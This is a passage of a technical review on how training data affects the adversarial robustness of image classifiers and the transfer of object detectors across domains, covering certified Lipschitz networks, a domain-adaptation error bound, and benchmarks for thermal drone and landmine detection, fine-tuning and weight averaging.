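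In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8 points over earlier 1-Lipschitz models by training larger networks, with 1 to 2 billion weights. On CIFAR-10, network size does not seem to be the main obstacle. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) trained 1-Lipschitz networks that fitted the training images almost perfectly with certified robustness but did much worse on new images.

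### Five points per doubling

Prach and Lampert also measured how certified accuracy grows with the number of training images. They trained the same networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, using more epochs for smaller subsets so that every run took the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the number of images added about 5 percentage points to certified accuracy, which reached 62 percent with all 50,000 images. Training longer on the same images helped much less.

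The straight line on a logarithmic axis is probably the middle of an S-shaped curve. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, certified accuracy started near chance and rose slowly at first. On MNIST, it flattened as it approached 100 percent. Accuracy kept rising with up to a million generated images in the style of CIFAR-10, but the gains eventually shrank for 1-Lipschitz networks of fixed size. The best published model with a million generated images reached 78.1 percent, about 6 points less than a straight line from 62 percent would predict. A filter trained on 940 million other images helped select its training set, so the model depends on more than a million images. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (October 2026) still quotes 5 points per doubling and describes such growth as unlikely to continue indefinitely.

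Robust classifiers may need so much data partly because they cannot use the very faint patterns that ordinary classifiers rely on. Prach and Lampert split the CIFAR-10 images into 3,072 components, ordered by how much the images vary along each. Removing the 512 strongest left only 2 percent of the variation, and people would see little in the resulting pictures. An ordinary network trained on what was left still reached 85 percent accuracy. A certifiable network got about 9 percent, no better than guessing among ten classes, because a tiny perturbation can erase such faint patterns. Certifiable networks therefore have to learn from the strong components, which seem harder to generalise from.

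Prach and Lampert also constructed an extreme case in which one faint feature determines the label, so ordinary learning is trivial. The strong features also determine the label, but through an arbitrary rule that a learner can only memorise case by case. Robust learning then requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with d. Real images follow more regular rules, so this result shows what can happen but doesn't estimate how many examples photographs require.

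### Scaling to 300 million images

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, extended the measurements to much larger sets. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million generated images, and fitted a formula of the same form as the Chinchilla law:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

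N is again the number of weights, but D now counts images instead of tokens. B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. According to the fit, extra computation is best used to increase N and D at about the same rate. A network half the optimal size can reach the same loss with about 10 percent more computation, which means about 2.2 times as many images. But if N is fixed, adding images does not reduce the term A/N^α.

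They trained their best network on 300 million different generated images, mixed with real ones. The table compares its results with the earlier ones on CIFAR-10 under the limit of 8 brightness steps.

| Training images | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 labelled | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| plus 500,000 unlabelled | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| 300 million generated, plus real ones | 93.7% | 73.7% |

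The last step used over 500 times as many images as the second row and added 11 points, or a little over one point per doubling. This probably overstates the benefit of the extra data, since the network was also larger. The tests also used different attacks.

The fitted curve flattens near 90 percent, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed. An extrapolation that long is unreliable, but the conclusion that scaling up current methods will not be enough does not depend on the exact figure. Two years later, *Lipschitz Thinking* still lists 74 percent as the best result.

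To find out what the ceiling means, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled their best network. Their average accuracy was 90.5 percent, close to the predicted ceiling, assuming that people would get all the other images right. The team judged that 727 of the altered images no longer showed the labelled object clearly or showed a different one. Without those images, the network scored 79.5 percent and people scored 96.5 percent. Some of the roughly 10-point gap between the ceiling and perfect accuracy is therefore a fault of the test. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the perturbations were designed to fool the network. Three researchers from the same team are also a small sample.

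### Detectors under attack

There seems to be no comparable curve for detectors. *LipSSD* (2026) describes certified defences for object detection as still at an early stage, and notes that adversarial training for detectors usually depends on one type of attack and may not protect against others. The theory also fits detectors less well, because they output many boxes and often learn from video frames that resemble each other. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends Bubeck and Sellke's theorem to models with several outputs and to examples that depend on earlier ones, but this kind of proof does not give the number of images a real detector needs.

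Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, studied a setting where collecting millions of images is infeasible. A fixed camera looks down on a street, and an attacker puts a printed patch on a car's roof to hide the car from the detector. They fine-tuned the detector with fewer than 1,000 labelled images per dataset, blacking out the background in some images and placing patches of random pixels on the cars. This raised the detector's confidence in attacked cars by up to 0.32 compared with other defences, and its confidence in unaltered cars stayed above 0.90. The threat is much narrower than an arbitrary change to every pixel, which may be why so few images helped. Confidence is also a weaker measure than mAP because it ignores false alarms and badly placed boxes.

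### What carries over to weather and sensor noise

These numbers don't reliably indicate how many images a detector needs to handle fog or a noisy sensor. In the two-Gaussian example with a million dimensions and one training example, the score is normally about 1 million. A worst-case change of 0.25 per dimension lowers it by about 3.2 million, while a random change of the same size moves it by about 4,000. Miller and colleagues' model of the accuracy line relies on the same difference between worst-case and random changes.

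Fog changes every image in a similar way, so weather is not random in this sense. Schmidt and colleagues note that their lower bound also holds for a single shift applied to all images, provided it is the worst one. Fog isn't chosen to exploit the errors in a detector's weights, so it should do much less harm than the worst shift of the same size. Consistent with this, Ramamonjison and colleagues achieved a large gain with about 115 unlabelled images of the test corruptions, without adversarial training.

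However, the worst-case figures are not an upper limit for weather either, because fog changes an image far more than attackers may in these tests. In the earlier example of a car in front of a wall, moderate fog removed 63 brightness levels of contrast at 50 metres, while the attacks change each pixel value by at most 8 levels. A certificate for small perturbations therefore gives no guarantee in fog. Sensor noise is more like these attacks, since it can also obscure the faint patterns that ordinary networks use. Carmon and colleagues trained their certified models with random noise, and adding 500,000 unlabelled pictures raised certified accuracy from 58.6 to 63.8 percent for changes of up to 2 brightness levels. This suggests that unlabelled images could also help a detector with a noisy camera, though the experiment measured certificates on small photographs and not accuracy on noisy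 ones.

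## What limits transfer from a narrow domain to an open-ended one

Bad weather, sensor noise and attacks change how a familiar scene looks. Moving a detector to a new setting can also bring a different camera, smaller objects, unfamiliar backgrounds and classes missing from its training set. A mathematical bound from 2010 helps separate the errors that more training images can remove from those that would remain.

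### An upper limit on the error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, considered a classifier with two classes that learns in one domain, the source, and then works in another, the target. They proved that

target error ≤ source error + D + λ

D is a distance between the two domains. To find it, take any two models that the network could become with some choice of weights, and measure how often they disagree on source images and how often on target images. D is the largest gap between these two rates over all pairs of models. The last term, λ, is the sum of the source and target errors of the single model that does best on both domains together. The proof has three steps:

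1. Call that best joint model h*. On a target image, the trained model can err only if h* errs too or if the two disagree. The target error is therefore at most the target error of h* plus the rate of disagreement on target images.
2. By the definition of D, the two models disagree on target images at most D more often than on source images.
3. On a source image they disagree only if at least one of them is wrong, so this rate is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding everything up gives the bound.

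More source images lower the source error, but D and λ depend only on the two domains and the architecture. In the following invented example, D is 0.15, λ is 0.05, and the source error follows a power law with a floor of 0.02.

| Source images | Source error | D + λ | Limit on target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 100,000 | 0.065 | 0.20 | 0.265 |
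| Unlimited | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Going from 1,000 to 100,000 images lowers the limit by 0.135. All further images together can lower it by only 0.045.

If images from the target domain make up a fraction f of the training distribution, the distance D shrinks to (1 − f)D. This decline is slow compared with the large gains from small target samples in earlier experiments, which shows how loose the bound can be. For large networks, the bound may not limit target error at all. If a network can tell foggy images from clear ones, some pair of models will agree on every clear image and disagree on every foggy one. D is then 1, and the bound allows any target error. The bound also does not cover bounding boxes. It is useful here for sorting the causes of failure, but the size of each has to be measured.

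### New conditions, cameras and object sizes

A condition absent from training is the clearest example of a large distance from the training data. For *COCO-O*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 6,782 web images that show COCO's 80 classes in six unusual forms: bad weather, paintings, handmade objects, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. Faster R-CNN, trained on ordinary COCO photographs, scored 37.4 on COCO and averaged 16.4 over the six forms, a loss of 56 percent. It scored highest in bad weather, at 25.1, where objects keep their shape and most of their texture. It scored 9.8 on sketches, which have neither colour nor texture.

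Changing the camera can greatly reduce a detector's accuracy, even when the objects stay the same. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) used recordings of the same drone flights from two thermal cameras, made by FLIR and InfraTec. They trained YOLOv8l, a 44-million-weight detector, on each camera's images and tested it on both. They measured accuracy as mAP at a lenient IoU threshold of 0.25.

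| Training camera | FLIR test | InfraTec test |
|---|---|---|
| FLIR | 0.625 | 0.459 |
| InfraTec | 0.614 | 0.690 |

Training on the InfraTec camera worked almost as well on FLIR images as training on FLIR itself, but the reverse transfer lost a third of the score. The bound cannot explain this asymmetry, because D and λ are the same in both directions. The cameras also had different viewpoints, fields of view and resolutions, so the sensor may not be the only cause. Processing inside a camera also matters. In one FLIR recording, the camera abruptly changed its contrast setting, and the detector lost a drone that was still visible.

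Object size causes two problems in the same benchmark. CST, the largest of its datasets, contains mostly tiny drones. With size measured as the square root of the bounding box's area, YOLOv8l missed 34 percent of drones between 16 and 32 pixels and 71 percent of those below 8 pixels, which is smaller than one cell of the finest grid on which the network looks for objects. More images of tiny drones may help little without a finer grid or a sharper camera. But the detector also missed 69 percent of drones between 32 and 96 pixels, which should be easier to see. These make up at most 1 percent of CST's labels, and Lenhard and colleagues think this scarcity is the likely reason. If so, a fairly small number of close-up images would help more than many more images with the usual mix of sizes.

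### Backgrounds, labelling rules and unfamiliar classes

A detector can learn to rely on an object's usual surroundings. *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (Chhipa, De and colleagues, 2024) tested three text-prompted detectors on COCO photographs in which a program replaced the background but kept the objects.

| Detector | Original background | Changed colours | Changed texture | Background chosen to cause errors |
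|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWL-ViT | 42.5 | 33.4 | 30.6 | 22.8 |
| YOLO-World | 49.8 | 29.3 | 28.4 | 24.6 |
| Grounding DINO | 40.4 | 44.4 | 43.9 | 34.7 |

YOLO-World lost about 40 percent of its score when only the background's colours or texture changed. Grounding DINO's score rose slightly, perhaps because the new backgrounds were less cluttered. The test probably understates the problem because Chhipa and colleagues gave each detector only the names of the classes present in the image, so a detector could not report an absent boat just because the image contained water.

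Some thermal cameras print the time or the temperature scale onto the picture, and the CST detector labeled isolated characters as drones. More images with the same overlays would not reduce these errors and might increase them. A background's share of the training set also does not predict how well a detector handles it. Scenes with buildings made up 43 percent of CST's training frames but had the lowest score, 0.573, while water scenes made up 9 percent and scored 0.999.

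Differences in labelling rules contribute to λ in the bound, because no single model can satisfy two contradictory sets of labels. Some drone datasets box only the body, while others include the arms and the blurred propellers. On the Hamburg2 test set, a detector trained on LRDDv3, a thermal dataset with generous boxes, scored 0.746 at the lenient threshold, compared with 0.685 for a detector trained on Hamburg2 itself. Under the stricter COCO rule, the LRDDv3 detector scored 0.358 and the Hamburg2 detector 0.495. The LRDDv3 detector apparently found the drones but drew boxes that did not match Hamburg2's labelling rule. Relabelling a few hundred images might fix such a difference, whereas collecting new images would not address its cause.

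Labelling errors can also look like a failure to generalise. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) found that a public dataset of realistic landmine replicas had the labels for its two mine types swapped in the shifted test set. Correcting the labels raised the YOLOv8 detectors' average AP50 on that set by about 25 points, with no change to their predictions. Anyone who trusted the original scores might have collected more training images to fix a problem that was in the test labels.

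An ordinary detector cannot identify classes it never saw in training, because it can only output names from a fixed list. A text-prompted (open-vocabulary) detector can attempt a new class, but how well it does still depends on its training data. Feng and colleagues tested two versions of one such detector, OV-DINO, on LVIS, which labels COCO's photographs with 1,203 classes instead of 80.

| Pretraining data | Frequent classes | Rare classes |
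|---|---|---|
| Objects365 (365 classes with boxes) | 29.4 | 15.6 |
| Objects365 and GoldG (captions linked to boxes) | 41.1 | 31.6 |

The added captions doubled the score on rare classes. The gain probably comes from the wider vocabulary, although the second version also had more images. Very high scores on supposedly new classes deserve some suspicion, because the detector may have seen those classes in pretraining. The usual COCO test withholds some classes during fine-tuning, but Feng and colleagues point out that these are common objects that often appear in the pretraining data.

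### The training source compared with the choice of detector

Lenhard and colleagues also compared how much the training set and the detector affect scores. On the CST test images, YOLOv8l scored between 0.131 and 0.747 depending on which of five training sets it was trained on. Seven versions of YOLOv8 and YOLO11, all trained on CST, scored between 0.648 and 0.759.

The comparison somewhat favours training source over choice of detector. One of the five training sets was CST itself, but without it the scores still range from 0.131 to 0.426, more than twice the range between detectors. All seven detectors also belong to the same family and started from random weights, so a more varied set of models might have made a larger difference.

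The number of images did not determine which source transferred best:

| Training set | Training frames | CST test | Hamburg2 test | LRDDv3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CST | 124,301 | 0.747 | 0.732 | 0.010 |
| Hamburg2 | 49,741 | 0.291 | 0.685 | 0.002 |
| LRDDv3 | 18,460 | 0.426 | 0.746 | 0.418 |

LRDDv3 is the smallest of the three sets, yet it transferred better to CST than Hamburg2 did. It includes only five frames per second, to avoid near-duplicates, and its footage covers cities, forests and open fields, whereas the Hamburg2 training images all come from one harbour. Transfer to LRDDv3 failed almost completely. This may be largely because LRDDv3 shows temperature in artificial colours and the other two sets show it in grey, but LRDDv3's drones were also filmed from the air. Testing the same detectors on a grey version of LRDDv3 would help to separate the two possible causes.

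The landmine benchmark covers a wider range of detectors, with 35 configurations from nine families. Lekhak and colleagues trained them on images from Italy and tested them on held-out images from the same collection and on images from the United States, where the slopes, camera angles, distances and mine appearance differed. YOLOv12-Small had the highest AP50 on the Italian images, at 0.908. On the American images, the best detector was RF-DETR-Large, a transformer, at 0.799. A demining team that chose a detector by its score on the Italian images would therefore not have picked the best one for the American images. RF-DETR-Large had a recall of 0.675, so even it missed about a third of the mines.

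### Broad pretraining as a way out

If the training images already cover many domains, the next domain should lie closer to at least some of them. This is the main argument for pretraining detectors on very large and varied collections. COCO-O offers a test with the architecture held fixed, because Mao and colleagues trained the same Faster R-CNN after different kinds of pretraining:

| Pretraining | COCO | COCO-O | Retained share |
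|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2 | 16.1 | 43% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 37.4 | 16.4 | 44% |
| ImageNet, about 21,000 classes | 38.9 | 18.7 | 48% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), then Objects365 | 42.1 | 19.3 | 46% |

Effective robustness here is a detector's COCO-O score minus 0.45 times its COCO score, with the factor fitted to 11 older detectors. Compared with ordinary ImageNet pretraining, adding Objects365 raised the COCO-O score by 2.9 points, but 2.1 of those points are predicted from the detector's higher COCO score. Using the larger ImageNet raised the COCO-O score by 2.3 points, of which only 0.7 are predicted in this way. Extra images with boxes therefore mostly improved the detector in general, while a broader set of classes, without any boxes, did more for robustness. But the differences are small, and each comes from a single comparison.

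Much larger models did far better. Among 53 strong detectors, EVA scored highest on COCO-O. It builds on an image network with about a billion weights and extensive pretraining. Detectors pretrained on pairs of images and text also did well. The best detector trained only on COCO and the standard ImageNet did not reach the top ten in effective robustness. This measure favours strong detectors, though. It is positive when a detector keeps more than 45 percent of its COCO score, and for any given share above that, it rises in proportion to the COCO score. Mao and colleagues also warn that large pretrained models may have been trained on cartoons and sketches, so the dispute over CLIP's robustness applies here too.

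In later tests of text-prompted detectors, Chhipa and colleagues report that OWL-ViT and YOLO-World kept about 60 percent of their COCO scores on COCO-O, while Grounding DINO kept 86 percent (41.5 out of 48.4). Grounding DINO's high absolute score on COCO-O may be real, but the 86 percent is doubtful because the 48.4 comes from the Grounding DINO paper, whereas in their own tests the detector received only the names of classes present in the image. Their other results also suggest that the two settings do not match. In those results, a slight increase in brightness appears to cut Grounding DINO's score from 48.4 to 26.1, yet Feng and colleagues found that it kept 67 percent of its score on average over all corruptions, most of them far more harmful.

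The team behind *Robust Onion* found only a weak link between the size of the pretraining set and the retained share. They degraded COCO photographs with pixelation, air turbulence and motion blur. The retained share had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.42 with the size of the pretraining set and 0.68 to 0.78 with the size of the model. Two comparisons on pixelated images control for more of the differences:

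- MM-Grounding-DINO, an open version of Grounding DINO, kept between 58 and 61 percent in its smallest size, whichever of four combinations of datasets it had learned from.
- GLEE, a detector trained on 18 datasets, kept 50, 70 or 84 percent depending on which of three image networks it used, with the same training data.

These results are compatible with those from COCO-O. Web collections contain many drawings and paintings, so more pretraining can help a detector recognise a drawn dog. They may contain few images as badly degraded as the test images, in which case the image network matters more. All of these text-prompted detectors date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones could behave differently.

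The choice of test set can also make transfer look safer than it is. ODinW-13, a popular collection of 13 small datasets for testing text-prompted detectors, includes jellyfish, lobsters and hands. On heavily pixelated images, detectors kept about 60 percent of their score on ODinW-13, nearly twice as much as on COCO or LVIS. The *Robust Onion* team traces the difference to large, isolated objects:

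| | ODinW-13 | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Objects no larger than 32 × 32 pixels | about 10% | about 42% |
| Images with a single object | about 50% | about 12% |

At the severity tested, pixelation shrinks the image to one sixteenth of its width before enlarging it again. An object 32 pixels wide is left with two pixels of detail across its width, and one 320 pixels wide with 20. Within COCO, detectors also kept a larger share of their score on large objects and on images with fewer than three objects, which supports the explanation. That share was almost the same for rare and common classes. A team that wants to detect distant pedestrians should therefore not rely on a high ODinW-13 score, even if the 13 datasets look varied.

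### What fine-tuning erases and what averaging restores

Few teams use a broad detector as it comes, because fine-tuning on their own images usually raises the score at home by a lot. Whether it also helps elsewhere depends on how far away "elsewhere" is. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned text-prompted detectors on one dataset and tested them on another, with these AP50 scores before and after:

| Fine-tuning images → test images | Grounding DINO | GLIP-T (A) |
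|---|---|---|
| Clear streets → same city with computed fog | 34.4 → 52.2 | 31.8 → 46.4 |
| Rendered streets → real streets | 45.0 → 68.9 | 44.3 → 68.7 |
| Photographs → watercolours | 51.6 → 59.0 | 38.9 → 35.3 |
| Photographs → comics | 57.7 → 51.8 | 30.3 → 16.8 |

Fine-tuning on one kind of street image helped with another, even when the fine-tuning images came from a computer game. Fine-tuning on photographs made both detectors worse on comics, and GLIP-T lost almost half its score there.

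A detector can lose nearly all its accuracy on classes absent from the fine-tuning set. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned GLIP-T (A) on some of COCO's classes, its score on those classes rose from 58.2 to 68.2, but its score on the left-out classes fell from 65.9 to 3.2. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it doesn't happen to every model. Under the same procedure, Grounding DINO's score on the left-out classes fell only from 57.1 to 56.7.

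*Robust Onion* fine-tuned another version of GLIP-T on BDD100K's driving images and tested it on real bad-weather images from DAWN and on COCO. For comparison, it also froze the whole detector and trained only small layers added to its image network.

| Fine-tuning | Trained weights | BDD100K | DAWN fog | DAWN rain | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 31.4 | 32.6 | 40.5 | 46.6 |
| Whole detector | 232 million | 66.4 | 31.6 | 36.4 | 3.0 |
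| Added layers only | 2.4 million | 55.2 | 34.0 | 41.3 | 33.4 |

The fall on COCO from 46.6 to 3.0 may matter less to a driving team than it appears to. A detector that scored 40 on COCO's eight or so traffic classes and zero on everything else would average about 4, so the fine-tuned model may have lost only the ability to detect objects unrelated to traffic, such as sofas and pizzas. But a detector meant for any road needs some of that ability, because a sofa can fall off a lorry. The losses in fog and rain matter more directly but are less certain, because the score over all DAWN images rose slightly, from 33.8 to 36.0, even though the score for each condition fell or stayed the same.

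Averaging weights is another way to keep some of the original knowledge. Medeiros, Belal and colleagues (2025), in *WiSE-OD*, applied to detectors a method that other researchers had developed for classifiers:

new weights = (1 − m) × original weights + m × fine-tuned weights

With m = 0.5, every weight is halfway between its values before and after fine-tuning. This takes no further training, and the resulting detector runs as fast as either original. Averaging only works if the two networks have the same layout. Fine-tuning presumably must also not have moved the weights too far, since averaging two unrelated networks usually doesn't produce a working one.

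A Faster R-CNN with COCO weights was fine-tuned on LLVIP, a set of thermal surveillance images of pedestrians, and tested with corruptions at the highest severity. The next table gives AP50, including results for a version in which only the detector's output layers were trained.

| Test images | COCO weights | Fine-tuned | Output layers only | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered thermal | 71.2 | 93.7 | 91.8 | 96.1 |
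| Gaussian noise | 59.2 | 67.5 | 75.1 | 86.7 |
| Snow | 33.7 | 13.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Fog | 59.6 | 50.9 | 87.1 | 84.5 |
| Reduced contrast | 47.5 | 0.0 | 51.5 | 10.6 |

Fine-tuning improved the detector on unaltered thermal images but made it worse than the original in snow and fog. Across 14 corruptions, the fine-tuned detector had a mean score of 56.4, compared with 75.1 for the detector produced by averaging. Averaging recovered about half of the 37 points that the fine-tuned detector lost to corruption, and it also raised the score on unaltered images.

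Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights recovered little of the loss under reduced contrast. The fine-tuned detector found nothing in those images, perhaps because it had learned to rely on warm people standing out brightly from a cold background. For a site where contrast may collapse, training only the output layers was much safer and lowered the score on ordinary images by less than two points. Medeiros and colleagues fixed m, the share given to the fine-tuned weights, at 0.5, so a team with some low-contrast test images could check whether a smaller m keeps more of the original ability. The original weights could already detect people, which are one of COCO's classes. They have much less to contribute for a class that COCO lacks, such as a landmine.

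### Sites whose conditions can be listed

A fixed camera above a factory gate avoids most of these problems. The sensor and viewpoint stay the same, objects pass at similar distances, the background hardly changes, and the owner chooses the classes and the labelling rule. Light, weather and season still vary, but a year of recordings will include most of this variation. The team can list the conditions, collect images of each, and test the detector on each separately.

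The team can also check whether the list is complete, since estimating the distance between two domains takes no labels. Ben-David and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell source images from target images. If it is right only half the time on new images, it can't tell them apart. If it is right 95 percent of the time, the two sets differ, and people can look at the images to find out how. The difference may be harmless, such as a new date stamp in the corner, so the team should label a small sample before collecting more data.

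Estimating how far new conditions lie from the training data requires a sample of those conditions, so it is impossible for conditions that nobody has recorded. A car that may drive anywhere will meet new cities, new vehicle types and odd combinations of weather and light, and the heavy tail of rare situations means that new ones will keep appearing. Broad pretraining helps by reducing the number of conditions that are new to the model, but it does not guarantee robustness to the rest.

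A team can measure how well its detector copes with new places by leaving out one city at a time, training on the others and testing on the missing one, much as XWOD proposes for kinds of weather. The number of cities then limits what the team can conclude, however many images each one supplies. If a detector works acceptably in ten new cities chosen at random, it could still fail in up to 26 percent of cities, at 95 percent confidence, by the same calculation as for independent test scenes. Lowering that limit to 5 percent takes 59 cities without a failure. These limits apply only while future cities resemble the cities the team sampled from, and they do not cover kinds of vehicle introduced after the test.
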